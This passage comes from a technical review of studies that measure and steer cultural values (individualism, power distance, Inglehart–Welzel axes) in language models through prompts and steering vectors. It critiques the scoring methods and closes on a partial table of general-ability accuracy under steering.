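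The individualism formula's weights of 35 suit national averages, which change by fractions of a point. A single model usually gives whole numbers, so if a change of layout moves its answer on job security from 2 to 3, its individualism score rises by 35 points. According to its website, Geert Hofstede's *Values Survey Module* is only for comparing matched samples from at least two societies, not for individuals or single groups. Asking one model to answer as people from several countries at least keeps the comparison between societies, which is lost when a study reports one score for an unprompted model.

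The questionnaire also performs poorly on people. Gerlach and Eriksson analysed answers from 22,863 people in 57 countries and calculated Cronbach's alpha, a measure of whether the questions in a scale vary together. Researchers usually want at least 0.7. The country-level figures were 0.04 for individualism and −0.71 for power distance. For a four-question scale, this means the questions had average correlations of about 0.01 and −0.12 with each other. The scores correlated at only 0.23 and 0.17 with Hofstede's published country scores.

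Most of the respondents were students. Hofstede had argued in an earlier dispute that poorly matched samples could explain results like these, so Gerlach and Eriksson repeated the analysis with only young female students. Alpha was still only 0.13 for individualism and −0.34 for power distance. If steering changes a model's individualism score, it is therefore worth checking which of the four answers changed, because a change in the importance of job security is a much narrower result than a change in individualism.

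### CDEval and the age of the evidence

Four questions per dimension is very few, and *CDEval* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to use more. The team had GPT-4 generate two-option questions for Hofstede's six dimensions, checked them by hand, and kept 2,953. Each question appears in three styles of wording, with the options in both orders, which makes six forms. The score is the share of answers that choose a given pole, and the three styles are weighted differently because some models answered "yes" to one of them regardless of the order.

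GPT-4 chose the individualist option 56% of the time and the high-power-distance option 24% of the time. But its individualism score was 44% on questions about work and 63% on questions about the arts, so a test with more workplace questions would have made it look more collectivist. Wang and colleagues also compared models with countries by dividing Hofstede's country scores by 100. This equates a country score of 60 with choosing the individualist option 60% of the time, which has the same weakness as rescaling $P$ to a survey scale.

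The newest models tested in these studies are Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, both from 2025. Pourdavood tested them on the World Values Survey rather than on Hofstede's dimensions. On questions chosen because countries disagree about them, Sonnet 4's answers correlated at 0.86 with Germany's averages, 0.77 with those of the United States and 0.28 with Libya's. Haiku 4.5 showed a similar pattern. These results don't show where the frontier models of late 2026 stand on individualism or power distance, and the scores of older models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o are a poor basis for guessing.

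### Spillover that comes from the scoring

Dang and colleagues measure spillover with the entanglement ratio:

$$E = \frac{|\Delta_{\text{unintended}}|}{|\Delta_{\text{intended}}|}$$

A ratio of 0 means the model moved only along the intended axis, and a ratio of 1 means it moved equally far along both. The two changes are differences between map coordinates. Each coordinate is a weighted sum of all ten answers, so the vertical coordinate gives some weight to the "horizontal" questions too.

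Suppose that each horizontal question has a weight of 0.30 on the horizontal axis and 0.05 on the vertical one. (These weights are invented.) Steering raises all five horizontal answers by one standard deviation and leaves the five vertical answers exactly where they were. The coordinates then change by

$$\Delta x = 5 \times 0.30 = 1.50, \qquad \Delta y = 5 \times 0.05 = 0.25$$

and $E = 0.25 / 1.50 \approx 0.17$. The steering was perfectly selective, but the scoring still reports spillover.

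Cross-weights probably don't by themselves explain the ratios of 0.72 to 0.81 that Dang and colleagues found when they steered with vectors alone. If all the answers changed equally, the cross-weights would have to be at least 0.72 times as large as the main weights to produce those ratios, and varimax is designed to avoid that. But answers rarely change equally. If steering mainly changes the answer to one question, and that question has weights of 0.25 and 0.12, the weights alone produce a ratio of 0.48. Determining how much of the reported spillover is real requires the actual weights and the change in each of the ten answers.

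The same arithmetic can hide spillover. Suppose the cross-weights are −0.05 instead, and steering raises the horizontal answers by one standard deviation and the vertical answers by one-sixth of a standard deviation. The vertical questions add $5 \times 0.30 \times \tfrac{1}{6} = 0.25$ to the vertical coordinate, and the horizontal questions subtract 0.25. $E$ is then zero, although all five vertical answers moved.

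Probabilities can also distort comparisons near 0 and 1, where they have little room to change. Suppose steering adds 1 point to the score difference on the intended questions and half a point on the others, so the side effect is half the intended effect. If both sets start at $P = 0.5$, the probabilities rise by 0.23 and 0.12, which keeps the ratio at about a half. But if the intended questions start at 0.95, they rise only to 0.98, while the others still go from 0.50 to 0.62. The side effect now appears about four times as large as the intended effect, even though the model's underlying preferences changed by the same amounts in both cases.

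Researchers can address both problems with little extra work. They can report the change in $z_{\text{pos}} - z_{\text{neg}}$ for each of the ten questions alongside the map coordinates. They can also calculate the value of $E$ that their weights would produce if this difference had changed only for the intended questions, and compare the measured $E$ with that value instead of with zero.

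## Steering individualism and whole national profiles

An AI assistant's advice about a family conflict tends to become less individualist when the user mentions coming from India or writes in Hindi. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) measured the size of each effect in Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Country and language in requests for advice

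Jeripity Venkata wrote ten dilemmas that end with "What should I do?" In one, an eldest child has a career opportunity abroad while ageing parents need support at home. In another, a manager is making a harmful mistake in a workplace where open objections count as disrespectful. The dilemmas came in four versions:

- in English, with no country
- in the local language, with no country
- in the local language, with a sentence such as "I am from India"
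- in English, with the same sentence

The English version with no country is the baseline. The other three cover Nigeria, India, China, Russia, Brazil, Mexico, South Korea, Germany and Japan. Two other models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, scored each of the 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and Jeripity Venkata averaged their scores. The average was 4.23 for the baseline, 3.94 in the local language, 3.71 in English with the country added, and 3.74 with both changes.

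The next table gives the effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A value of −0.5 means replies became half a standard deviation more collectivist. The 95% intervals are in brackets.

| Model | Local language instead of English | Country named in English |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.75 (−1.42 to −0.18) | −1.21 (−1.86 to −0.72) |
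| GPT-5.4 | −0.32 (−1.00 to 0.28) | −0.61 (−1.28 to −0.06) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.39 (−1.13 to 0.27) | −0.55 (−1.35 to 0.13) |

Every estimate points toward collectivism, and country has a larger estimated effect than language in each model. Jeripity Venkata calls the country effect large in all three models, but the interval for Claude's estimate includes zero.

The intervals are wide partly because the baseline has only ten replies per model, one for each dilemma. The judges' instructions also named the user's country (the United States for the baseline), so the judges may have scored similar replies differently depending on the country. Nigeria provides a partial check because its local-language prompts are in English and, without the country sentence, have the same wording as the baseline. Replies to those prompts averaged 4.17, close to the baseline's 4.23. Naming Nigeria in the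 prompt lowered the average to about 3.78.

Comparing local-language prompts with and without the country sentence avoids both problems. Adding the sentence lowered the average by 0.20 points, but the change ranged from −0.53 for Mexico to +0.17 for Brazil. Hindi had an unusually strong effect by itself. Without any mention of India, the Hindi replies averaged 3.15, compared with 4.03 for the other eight countries. Jeripity Venkata used machine translation and acknowledges that formal Hindi may sound deferential whatever advice is given.

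When both the English and local-language prompts named the country, switching from English to the local language made Claude's replies 0.14 points more collectivist (p = 0.017) and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist (p = 0.034). GPT-5.4 showed no significant difference. Correcting for three tests would require p below about 0.0167, so the opposite directions for Claude and Gemini are only suggestive.

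Jeripity Venkata's main conclusion is that the models are too individualist for the countries they advise, by 0.76 points on average. This conclusion is less secure than the comparisons between prompts because it relies on a benchmark built from the World Values Survey. On authority, the benchmark puts China at exactly 1 and Mexico at exactly 5. A national average can reach the end of an answer scale only if every respondent chooses that answer, so rescaling the survey data has probably exaggerated the differences between countries. At least one question also seems to be mislabelled. Jeripity Venkata uses question 31 for obedience, but Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, list it under gender equality.

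The judges also scored each reply for autonomy, deference to authority and family orientation. Jeripity Venkata reports these scores by model and by dilemma, but not for the four versions of the prompt, so it is unclear whether naming India changed only individualism or also deference. Anyone could calculate this from the replies and scores Jeripity Venkata released.

### A feature for individualism

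Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, looked for individualism inside a model instead. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation $z$ as a long list of features $f$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$f = \sigma(zW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat z = fW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a simple function that can set a feature to zero. Training minimises

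$$\|z - \hat z\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalises using many features. Researchers hope that each feature will then correspond to a single concept. Each feature also has its own direction in activation space, stored in $W_{\text{dec}}$, which they can use as a steering vector. If one feature represented only individualism, steering with it might cause less spillover than steering with an average difference between texts.

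Zhang and colleagues mainly studied personality, but they ran a pilot on individualism. They took 16 claims from the Individualism–Collectivism Scale of Singelis and colleagues (1995). For each claim, the language model Qwen3-235B-Instruct wrote 20 situations, each with an individualist and a collectivist reaction, which made 320 pairs of reactions. The researchers kept features active on at least 64 more texts from one side than the other and tested them by steering.

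They print excerpts for two features, one from layer 8 and one from layer 22. Without steering, the model answered that independence and interdependence both matter but that interdependence matters more. Steering either feature at a scale of +20 made the model favour independence and self-reliance. At −20, it favoured interdependence without first saying that both matter. The shift toward individualism is easy to see, but the shift toward collectivism is slight because the model already leaned that way.

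In the personality experiments, Zhang and colleagues kept the scale to ±5 to limit damage to the text. The scale multiplies the largest activation the feature reached in training. If the pilot defines it the same way, ±20 is a very strong intervention, at 20 times that activation. The excerpts are still coherent, but they are only a sentence or two long.

This evidence is qualitative. The pilot has no scores, no averages over questions and no comparison with an ordinary steering vector. Zhang and colleagues mention "numerous feature candidates", but their personality work gives reasons for caution about such candidates:

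- A language model accepted 286 of 723 candidate features as valid. Three psychologists accepted 138, of which only 103 were among the model's choices.
- One feature was active on 88% of the highly conscientious texts and 10% of the others, but steering with it barely changed the model's answers.

Neither Jeripity Venkata nor Zhang and colleagues measured whether steering individualism also changed another value dimension. Zhang and colleagues report looking for wider effects when steering personality, but not when steering individualism. Steering toward extraversion, for instance, improved teamwork and worsened attention to detail.

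This omission matters more because of the choice of scale. Singelis and colleagues distinguish horizontal forms of individualism and collectivism, in which people regard each other as equals, from vertical forms, which accept differences in rank. The pilot's pairs contrast only individualist and collectivist reactions, so a feature identified from them could also represent an attitude to hierarchy.

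### Why a country prompt can't test independent control

A country prompt such as "I am from India" targets every dimension at once, because it carries information about religion, family, hierarchy and trust as well as individualism. If the reply becomes both more collectivist and more deferential, both changes may be appropriate. The entanglement ratio is then meaningless, because no dimension counts as unintended.

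Two models could give identical answers to every prompt that names a country, yet produce them in different ways. One might have a separate internal control for each value and adjust all of them to match the country. The other might have no separate controls and have memorised a complete set of answers for each country. Their answers would differ only on a request such as "a typical Indian, except not religious", which doesn't match any country.

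Comparing many countries does not solve this, because individualism correlates with power distance and wealth. A statistical analysis could estimate how a model's answers vary with a country's individualism, but the model would still have changed its whole profile with each country.

Country prompts can give some evidence of which combinations of values a model can reach. A model that accurately imitates both Russia and Puerto Rico can reach two opposite corners of the Inglehart–Welzel map, but it may still be unable to start from Danish values and change only one of them.

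A model's picture of a country may also be wrong, so naming the country can bring in associations that a survey would not support. In Jeripity Venkata's benchmark, Japan is the most individualist of the ten countries, but naming Japan in an English prompt lowered the average score from a baseline of 4.23 to 3.50. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to an old stereotype of Japan in the training data. The benchmark's flaws make the size of the error uncertain.

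### Contexts that move many values

Even text with no obvious connection to culture can change a model's scores on many values. In 2023, Kovač and colleagues gave an early version of ChatGPT questionnaires on Schwartz's ten personal values and Hofstede's six dimensions. Before each question, the model had a short conversation about chess, history, poetry, grammar or a joke. The topic significantly affected all 16 scores. Presenting the questions as a chat, a configuration file, LaTeX or computer code also affected all 16.

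Adding a Wikipedia paragraph about a type of music affected all of Schwartz's values except power, and all of Hofstede's dimensions except power distance and masculinity. Some shifts had a plausible direction, such as higher indulgence after a conversation about jokes than after one about grammar. Others are harder to explain, such as lower benevolence, universalism and self-direction when the questions were asked in C++ code rather than in the chat format.

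Kovač and colleagues repeated every questionnaire with 50 random orders of the answer options, so even small shifts could be statistically significant. The model is also more than three years old. Still, the result suggests a useful control for steering experiments. If a prompt about individualism also changes indulgence scores, researchers should check whether an irrelevant prompt of the same length changes them too.

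### A direction for "answer as a local"

Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, compared prompts that name a country with prompts written in its language. The tests mostly covered likely personal names, cities and cultural facts. In Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali, most of the models did worse when only the language indicated the culture than when an English prompt said where the user lived. The gap was usually above 10 percentage points and reached 68 for one small multilingual model in Bengali. Adding a single local word, such as the name of a dish or currency, closed much of the gap.

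Naming the country also made short stories more alike and more stereotyped. Veselovsky and colleagues therefore tried steering vectors, which they calculated from pairs of prompts that differed in language or in whether they mentioned the country. In Gemma 2 9B, a vector built from one task, such as choosing a name, also worked on others, such as choosing a city. The steered answers were less stereotyped and kept the variety of answers to prompts that didn't name a country.

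The researchers also report preliminary evidence for a vector, shared across cultures, that moves answers toward whichever culture goes with the language of the prompt. Unlike a vector for individualism, it could make a model more individualist in German and less so in Hindi, if it affected values as well as facts. The tasks were about names, places and customs, so they don't show whether it affects values.

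### Changing the language of a survey

Language seems to have more influence on survey opinions than on such facts. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, asked eight models to estimate how people would answer 144 questions from the World Values Survey. The models gave a percentage for each option, which the researchers compared with the answers of a country's respondents:

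$$A = 1 - \text{mean}\left(\frac{\text{WD}}{N - 1}\right)$$

$N$ is the number of options, and WD is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how many answers would have to move, and how far, to turn one set of percentages into the other. A perfect match scores 1. If a model puts every answer one option too high on a four-option question, it scores $1 - 1/3 \approx 0.67$.

Liu and colleagues tested eight languages and ten countries. These are their average scores for China and Germany:

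| Prompt | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| English, no country | 0.812 | 0.841 |
| Local language, no country | 0.837 | 0.861 |
| English, answer as a member of the country | 0.836 | 0.861 |
| Local language, answer as a member of the country | 0.859 | 0.877 |
| English, with country and five real sets of answers | 0.860 | 0.858 |
| Local language, with country and five real sets of answers | 0.877 | 0.890 |

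Changing the language improved the match in over 82% of the 240 comparisons across models, countries and methods, but the gains were small. For China, using Chinese alone improved the match about as much as moving 7% of the answers by one place on a four-option question would.

Liu and colleagues conclude that changing the prompt's language steers models more effectively than existing methods. For these two countries, though, it worked about as well on average as naming the country in an English prompt, and GPT-5, the newest model they tested, did better with the country's name. For Germany, GPT-5 scored 0.883 in English, 0.880 in German and 0.913 when told in English to answer as a German. Switching to the local language added almost nothing for either country once the prompt named it.

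These scores also can't show spillover, because they average over all 144 questions and a better match on religion could offset a worse match on trust. Reporting the change for each dimension would at least show which parts of the national profile the language changes.

### One vector for a whole country

A steering vector can stand for a country in the same way as a prompt. Dao-Sy and colleagues included such vectors as a comparison when they tested a new way of imitating countries. Their main benchmark, MultiTP, describes crashes in which a self-driving car must spare one of two groups. The groups differ in one of six attributes: species, sex, age, fitness, social status or number. Each country therefore has six preferences, such as how often people spare the young rather than the old. The error is the distance between the model's six rates $m_d$ and the country's six rates $h_d$:

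$$\text{error} = \sqrt{\sum_{d=1}^{6}(m_d - h_d)^2}$$

For each of 20 countries, the researchers calculated a vector from pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt asked for answers from someone who held the country's characteristic values, and the other asked for the opposite values. They added the vector to layer 32 of Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters. This reduced the average error only from 0.454 to 0.430, while their own method had an average error of 0.346.

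Dao-Sy and colleagues suggest that a single fixed direction is a poor fit for a target with six parts. This is plausible, just as movement along one diagonal can't reach every country on the Inglehart–Welzel map. But the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. The researchers used the same strength, 1.5, for every country, so the model may not have come as close to each country as its vector allowed. They acknowledge that a better search for the vector might have helped.

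The small improvement may also have had nothing to do with culture, because a model can lower its error just by being less extreme. In a separate check, Dao-Sy and colleagues divided the difference between the model's scores for the two options by a fixed number, which pulls every decision toward 50–50. Dividing by 3 reduced Phi-4's error to 0.420, and dividing by 8 reduced it to 0.381. Both errors were lower than those with the country vectors, even though this method uses no information about a country's culture.

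### Stating the values one by one

A prompt could describe someone's values separately instead of leaving the model to infer them from a country's name. Dao-Sy and colleagues tried this with a profile that states ten values from the World Values Survey, including religiosity, trust, national pride and views on raising children. With the profile, Phi-4's error was 0.452, almost the same as the 0.454 without any prompt. Two other country prompts gave errors of 0.455 and 0.459.

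Spelling out the values made no clear difference on this test. However, knowing that someone is moderately proud of their country is little help in predicting whether they would spare a younger or an older pedestrian. A fairer test would use questions about the values in the profile.

The researchers' own method also uses profiles of this kind. It combines the model's answers under four descriptions per country, three for different age groups and one for the whole population. To test whether the right profile mattered, they gave the model the profile of another country chosen at random. The error rose only from 0.356 to 0.357 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.395 to 0.412 in Qwen2.5-14B. Across both models and two kinds of wrong profile, the correct profile did better in only 10 to 12 of the 20 countries. Most of the method's improvement therefore doesn't seem to depend on describing the right country.

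Kovač and colleagues tested independent control more directly. They told models to express one Hofstede dimension at a time, such as individualism, and measured all six on a scale from 0 to 1. Their controllability score is the targeted dimension's score minus the average of the other five. A model told to express individualism that scores 0.9 on it and 0.5 on each of the others gets 0.4.

But averaging the other dimensions can hide spillover. Suppose individualism is again 0.9, power distance has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1, indulgence has risen from 0.5 to 0.9, and the other three dimensions remain at 0.5. The five untargeted dimensions still average 0.5, so controllability is still 0.4 despite two large side effects. Comparing each dimension's score before and after the prompt would reveal them.

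Dang and colleagues' basic and detailed country prompts allow a comparison on survey values, but the detailed prompt specifies a whole national profile. To test independent control, researchers would need to change one statement in such a profile, for example from "moderately religious" to "highly secular", and leave the other nine unchanged. Any change in the answers about trust, national pride or obedience would count as spillover.

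## Steering the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map

Country prompts target a whole national profile at once. Dang and colleagues instead built a separate steering vector for each axis of the map, so they could steer a model along one axis and measure how far it also moved along the other. Dang and Masud published a first version in May 2026. The longer version, from June, adds combinations of vectors and prompts, significance tests and a check on general ability. In both versions, the researchers tried to make Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B imitate Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam.

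### The interventions

The researchers first had to decide where in the model to add each vector. They tried each layer in turn at a steering strength of α = 0.2 and kept the four layers where steering changed the answers most strongly and consistently:

- Llama: layers 8, 9, 11 and 12, out of 28
- Gemma: layers 12 to 15, out of 34
- Qwen: layers 16 to 19, out of 36

This search favours layers where steering has a large effect, whether or not the effect stays on one axis. Other layers might have given weaker steering with less spillover, but the researchers didn't look for them.

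The models responded very differently. In the first version, steering changed eight of the ten questions by at least 0.25 in Qwen, but only three in Llama. In Gemma, the petition question changed by nearly 2.0. This figure is presumably in units of the survey scale, since a probability can't change by more than 1. Petition answers run from 1 to 3, so the change covers nearly the entire range. Much of Gemma's movement along the horizontal axis may therefore come from the petition dilemmas, which barely tracked people's survey answers in the Vietnamese test.

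The June version compares five ways of changing a model's position:

- the steering vector alone
- the basic country prompt
- the detailed country prompt
- Hybrid 1, which adds the ordinary vector while the model is reading the detailed prompt
- Hybrid 2, which does the same with a vector recalculated for that country, by putting the detailed prompt in front of every training dilemma

Both hybrids use the formula $h' = h(S) + \alpha v$ and differ only in $v$. Here $h(S)$ is the activation when the model has read prompt $S$.

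To choose α for a country, Dang and colleagues built a provisional vector from 180 of the 300 training dilemmas. They tried strengths from 0 to 0.6 on the other 120 and picked the one that brought the model closest to the country's position on the map. Then they rebuilt the vector from all 300 and evaluated it on the 300 test dilemmas. The first version used a fixed α of 0.2 for Qwen and Gemma and 0.4 for Llama.

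The researchers chose α, like the layers, without accounting for spillover. A strength that shifts both axes scores better than one that shifts a single axis if it leaves the model closer to the country. They also report only one strength per country, without saying whether they applied it to the horizontal vector, the vertical vector or both.

### How far the other axis moves

These are the average entanglement ratios (unintended movement divided by intended movement) that Dang and colleagues report, with standard deviations:

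| Model and method | All dilemmas | Family | Legal | Workplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, vector only | 0.72 ± 0.07 | 0.55 ± 0.12 | 0.52 ± 0.14 | 0.81 ± 0.09 |
| Llama, Hybrid 1 | 0.53 ± 0.19 | 0.47 ± 0.13 | 0.36 ± 0.13 | 0.83 ± 0.23 |
| Gemma, vector only | 0.77 ± 0.10 | 0.56 ± 0.07 | 0.77 ± 0.10 | 0.88 ± 0.06 |
| Gemma, Hybrid 1 | 0.73 ± 0.07 | 0.59 ± 0.13 | 0.67 ± 0.13 | 0.89 ± 0.14 |
| Qwen, vector only | 0.81 ± 0.14 | 0.83 ± 0.14 | 0.79 ± 0.20 | 0.73 ± 0.15 |
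| Qwen, Hybrid 1 | 0.74 ± 0.03 | 0.72 ± 0.07 | 0.71 ± 0.05 | 0.80 ± 0.07 |

The overall ratios for vectors alone mean that a model meant to move along one axis moved at an angle of 36 to 39 degrees to it, where 45 degrees would mean equal movement along both axes. The first version gave similar ratios, from 0.7 to 0.9.

Adding the country profile lowered the overall ratio in all three models, but only Llama's fell by much. The reductions for Gemma and Qwen were smaller than the standard deviations of their vector-only ratios.

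The profile didn't help on the workplace dilemmas, where the ratio rose slightly in every model. Dang and colleagues suggest that professional norms are especially tightly coupled inside the models. That fits the results for Llama and Gemma, but with the vector alone, Qwen had less spillover on workplace dilemmas than on family or legal ones. Each setting also has only about ten test dilemmas per survey question, so a few workplace dilemmas that happen to involve both axes, such as the one about religious holidays, could raise the ratio without providing much evidence about professional norms.

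The hybrid figures are harder to interpret than the vector-only ones because the detailed prompt, which describes a country's values on both axes, moves the model in two dimensions before the vector has any effect. The researchers don't specify whether they measured E from the model's position with or without the prompt. If they measured it from the position without the prompt, the ratio mixes the prompt's effect with the vector's; otherwise, it describes the vector's effect on a model that already has the prompt.

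They also state that the coupling persists when they steer with prompts alone, but they give no ratio for that condition.

### What the ratio leaves out

The single letter E covers two different quantities. Writing $\Delta x$ for movement along the horizontal axis and $\Delta y$ for movement along the vertical one, they are

$$E_H = \frac{|\Delta y|}{|\Delta x|} \quad \text{when steering horizontally,}$$

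$$E_V = \frac{|\Delta x|}{|\Delta y|} \quad \text{when steering vertically.}$$

The published table doesn't give separate ratios of unintended to intended movement for horizontal and vertical steering. Dang and colleagues also plot each model's path as α changes, and the paths for the two vectors nearly overlap. If they overlapped completely along a line that rises 0.8 units for every unit to the right, the ratio would be 0.8 for horizontal steering and $1/0.8 = 1.25$ for vertical steering, with an average of about 1.03. When both paths follow the same straight line, the average of the two ratios is at least 1, whatever the slope.

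The reported averages are all below 1. If they give equal weight to both axes, the two vectors can't move the models along exactly the same line. For example, if both ratios were 0.77, the horizontal vector would move the model at about 38 degrees to the horizontal axis and the vertical vector at about 52 degrees. The 15-degree gap would be easy to miss on a plot, but it matters because combining movements in two different directions can, in principle, reach any nearby point on the map.

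$E$ also doesn't show the direction of the change on the other axis. Suppose steering makes a model one unit more secular. Then $E = 0.8$ whether the model also becomes 0.8 units more self-expressive or 0.8 units more survival-oriented. The first change follows the usual path of modernisation, while the second moves the model toward Russia's corner of the map.

E also loses the sign of the intended movement, which here seems to be the opposite of what the method implies. According to the formula, a positive α should push the model toward self-expression values. However, when Dang and Masud added the horizontal vector at α = 0.2, Llama moved 0.17 to 0.26 units toward survival values in all three settings. In the first version, they also report a shift of 1.0 toward survival values for Gemma on the legal dilemmas. The code may subtract the activations in the reverse order, which would be harmless.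 If not, the vectors have the opposite of their intended effect. E would be the same in both cases, and Dang and Masud don't discuss the reversal in either version.

A third weakness is that E becomes unstable when the intended movement is close to zero. At α = 0.2, the horizontal vector moved Qwen 0.15 units toward self-expression on the workplace dilemmas and 0.22 units toward survival on the legal ones. Across all settings, these movements nearly cancelled out, leaving a total horizontal shift of −0.0013. If the vertical shift were 0.05, E would be about 38. If the horizontal shift had been −0.0003 instead, E would be about 167, although the two results would look the same on the map.

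Qwen's overall ratio in the table is 0.81, which would require a vertical shift of only about 0.001, given its horizontal shift of −0.0013. Gemma's figures are also hard to match. On the legal dilemmas, the horizontal vector moved Gemma 1.0 unit along the intended axis and 2.3 units along the other, a ratio of 2.3, but the table lists 0.77 ± 0.10.

The table probably summarises a different set of runs, perhaps with other strengths or vectors built from other dilemmas. Dang and colleagues don't explain what the averages and standard deviations cover. Until they do, the ratios suggest that spillover is large in all three models, but they shouldn't be treated as precise enough to rank them. Reporting $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ separately for each vector would avoid all these problems.

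### How far steering can go

Increasing α moves the models along a curve, but Dang and colleagues found that the movement levels off at around α = 0.5 to 0.6. They don't explain why, but two mechanisms are plausible. The probability of choosing an option can't go below 0 or above 1, so a question stops contributing to the movement once the model is nearly certain of its answer. Language models also rescale their activations between steps, so when the added vector is already much larger than the original activation, increasing it further has little effect.

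Movement levelled off before Llama reached its targets. For India, Mexico and Vietnam, the best strength in Hybrid 1 was 0.54, which is in the range where further increases have almost no effect. The next table gives the distance on the map between each model and the real country (smaller is better).

| Country and model | No intervention | Detailed prompt | Hybrid 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Denmark** | | | |
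| Llama | 1.71 | 1.68 | 1.30 |
| Gemma | 2.14 | 1.19 | 1.63 |
| Qwen | 2.08 | 2.03 | 0.48 |
| **India** | | | |
| Llama | 2.45 | 2.20 | 1.86 |
| Gemma | 3.66 | 2.55 | 0.75 |
| Qwen | 3.59 | 2.40 | 0.63 |
| **Mexico** | | | |
| Llama | 2.65 | 2.76 | 2.05 |
| Gemma | 3.90 | 3.02 | 1.60 |
| Qwen | 3.81 | 3.48 | 0.59 |
| **Vietnam** | | | |
| Llama | 1.80 | 1.53 | 1.14 |
| Gemma | 3.05 | 1.18 | 1.67 |
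| Qwen | 2.97 | 2.87 | 0.30 |

To test whether these improvements could be due to the choice of dilemmas, the researchers recalculated the distances on 10,000 random resamples of the test set and corrected for multiple comparisons. Both hybrids brought the models significantly closer to the target country in every case except Gemma with Denmark. The basic country prompt did so in only one of 12 cases, and it moved Llama slightly away from India and Mexico.

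Steering a model close to a country is evidently different from controlling the two axes separately. Llama had the least spillover in the hybrid condition but ended up farther than Qwen from all four countries. Qwen came within 0.63 units of each, with an overall E of 0.74.

### Why Qwen can match three countries without separate control

Without steering, the models give highly secular and self-expressive answers to the dilemmas. Even on the direct survey questions, Dang and Masud found Qwen and Gemma more extreme than any national average. India, Mexico and Vietnam are more traditional and more survival-oriented than the unsteered models. To get closer to any of these countries, Qwen needs to move down and to the left on the map, and a coupled vector moves it in roughly that direction.

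A little geometry shows how much accuracy this requires. If a country is at distance $D$ from the model, and steering moves the model along a straight line at an angle $\theta$ to the direct route, the closest it can get is

$$d = D \sin\theta$$

Qwen starts 3.59 units from India and ends 0.63 units away. A straight path aimed 10 degrees off target would come equally close. The corresponding angles are 9 degrees for Mexico and 6 degrees for Vietnam. So a model could come this close by moving along one diagonal that pointed in roughly the right direction.

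The prompts also helped steer Qwen. Dang and colleagues found that the detailed country profile changed both the direction and the length of its path. Each profile therefore gives the vector a different starting point and line, and choosing α only means picking the best point along that line. For Gemma, however, they describe the prompt mainly as amplifying movement in the vector's existing direction.

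None of this requires the ability to change secular values without changing self-expression. To show that ability, Qwen would have to start from, say, its imitation of Vietnam and become as secular as Denmark without becoming more self-expressive. The researchers didn't try this.

A good overall match can also conceal errors in particular settings. Dang and colleagues measure how much of the gap to a country steering closes on each axis:

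$$\rho = \frac{s - b}{h - b}$$

Here $b$ is the model's original coordinate, $s$ its coordinate after steering, and $h$ the country's coordinate. A value of 1 means the model lands exactly on the target, a value above 1 means it overshoots, and a negative value means it moves the wrong way. On the legal dilemmas, Qwen overshot Vietnam on both axes (1.10 and 1.15) and Mexico on the horizontal axis (1.16). Across all the dilemmas, however, its position for Vietnam was only 0.30 units off. Someone who used the model steered toward Vietnam for legal questions would get answers more traditional and survival-oriented than the Vietnamese average.

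### Gemma and Denmark

Denmark is a harder target for Gemma because it requires movement in opposite directions on the two axes. Gemma needs to become more self-expressive and, given its extreme starting position, apparently less secular. A vector that pushes the model down and to the left makes it less secular but also less self-expressive.

This matches the result in Hybrid 1. Across the three settings, Gemma closed between 0.22 and 0.54 of the gap on the vertical axis. On the horizontal axis, the fraction was between −0.40 and −0.17, so Gemma moved away from Denmark in every setting.

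Suppose Gemma starts 1.9 units too secular and 1.0 unit short of Denmark on self-expression. (The individual gaps are invented, but together they give a distance of 2.15, about the same as the real one.) If steering closes 0.4 of the first gap, 1.14 units remain. If the value on the other axis is −0.3, that gap grows to 1.3 units. The total distance falls to

$$\sqrt{1.14^2 + 1.3^2} \approx 1.73$$

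The model is now closer to Denmark overall, even though its answers on trust, tolerance and the other horizontal-axis questions have moved further from Denmark's. A search based only on total distance would accept this as an improvement.

A negative α wouldn't solve the problem either, because it would push Gemma toward Danish self-expression values while making it even more secular. The hybrid search excluded negative strengths because the researchers expected the prompt to have already moved the model in the right direction. Dang and colleagues conclude that Gemma's two axes can't be controlled independently for Denmark in any of the three settings. Their experiment supports only the narrower claim that a single strength doesn't control the axes independently, since they didn't try giving the horizontal and vertical vectors different strengths.

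The prompt may also explain part of the movement. The Danish profile contains an apparently miscoded answer on happiness and describes someone who only "might" sign a petition, and both answers pull toward survival values. The strength in Hybrid 1 was just 0.06, so the profile could account for much of the movement. Breaking down the prompt's effect by axis would have settled this, but Dang and colleagues don't do so.

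The detailed prompt alone brought Gemma to within 1.19 units of Denmark, closer than either hybrid. Hybrid 1 ended 1.63 units away, and Hybrid 2, with a strength of 0.54, ended 2.09 units away. The search for Hybrid 1's strength included α = 0, which is the same as using the prompt alone, so the strength that looked best on the 120 training dilemmas did worse on the test dilemmas than no steering. The same thing happened with Hybrid 1 for Vietnam. At least for Gemma, the choice of α seems to depend quite heavily on which dilemmas the researchers used to make it.

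### The cost to general ability

Steering strong enough to change a model's values may also make it less capable. Dang and colleagues checked this with 1,000 questions from Global-MMLU, a multilingual test of general knowledge and reasoning. Accuracy was as follows:

| Condition | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 58.5% | 73.4% | 60.8% |
| Basic prompt | 58.7% | 71.8% | 59.3% |
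| Detailed prompt | 59.8% | 71.9% | 56.2% |
| Vector only | 56.1% | 70.7% | 56.4% |
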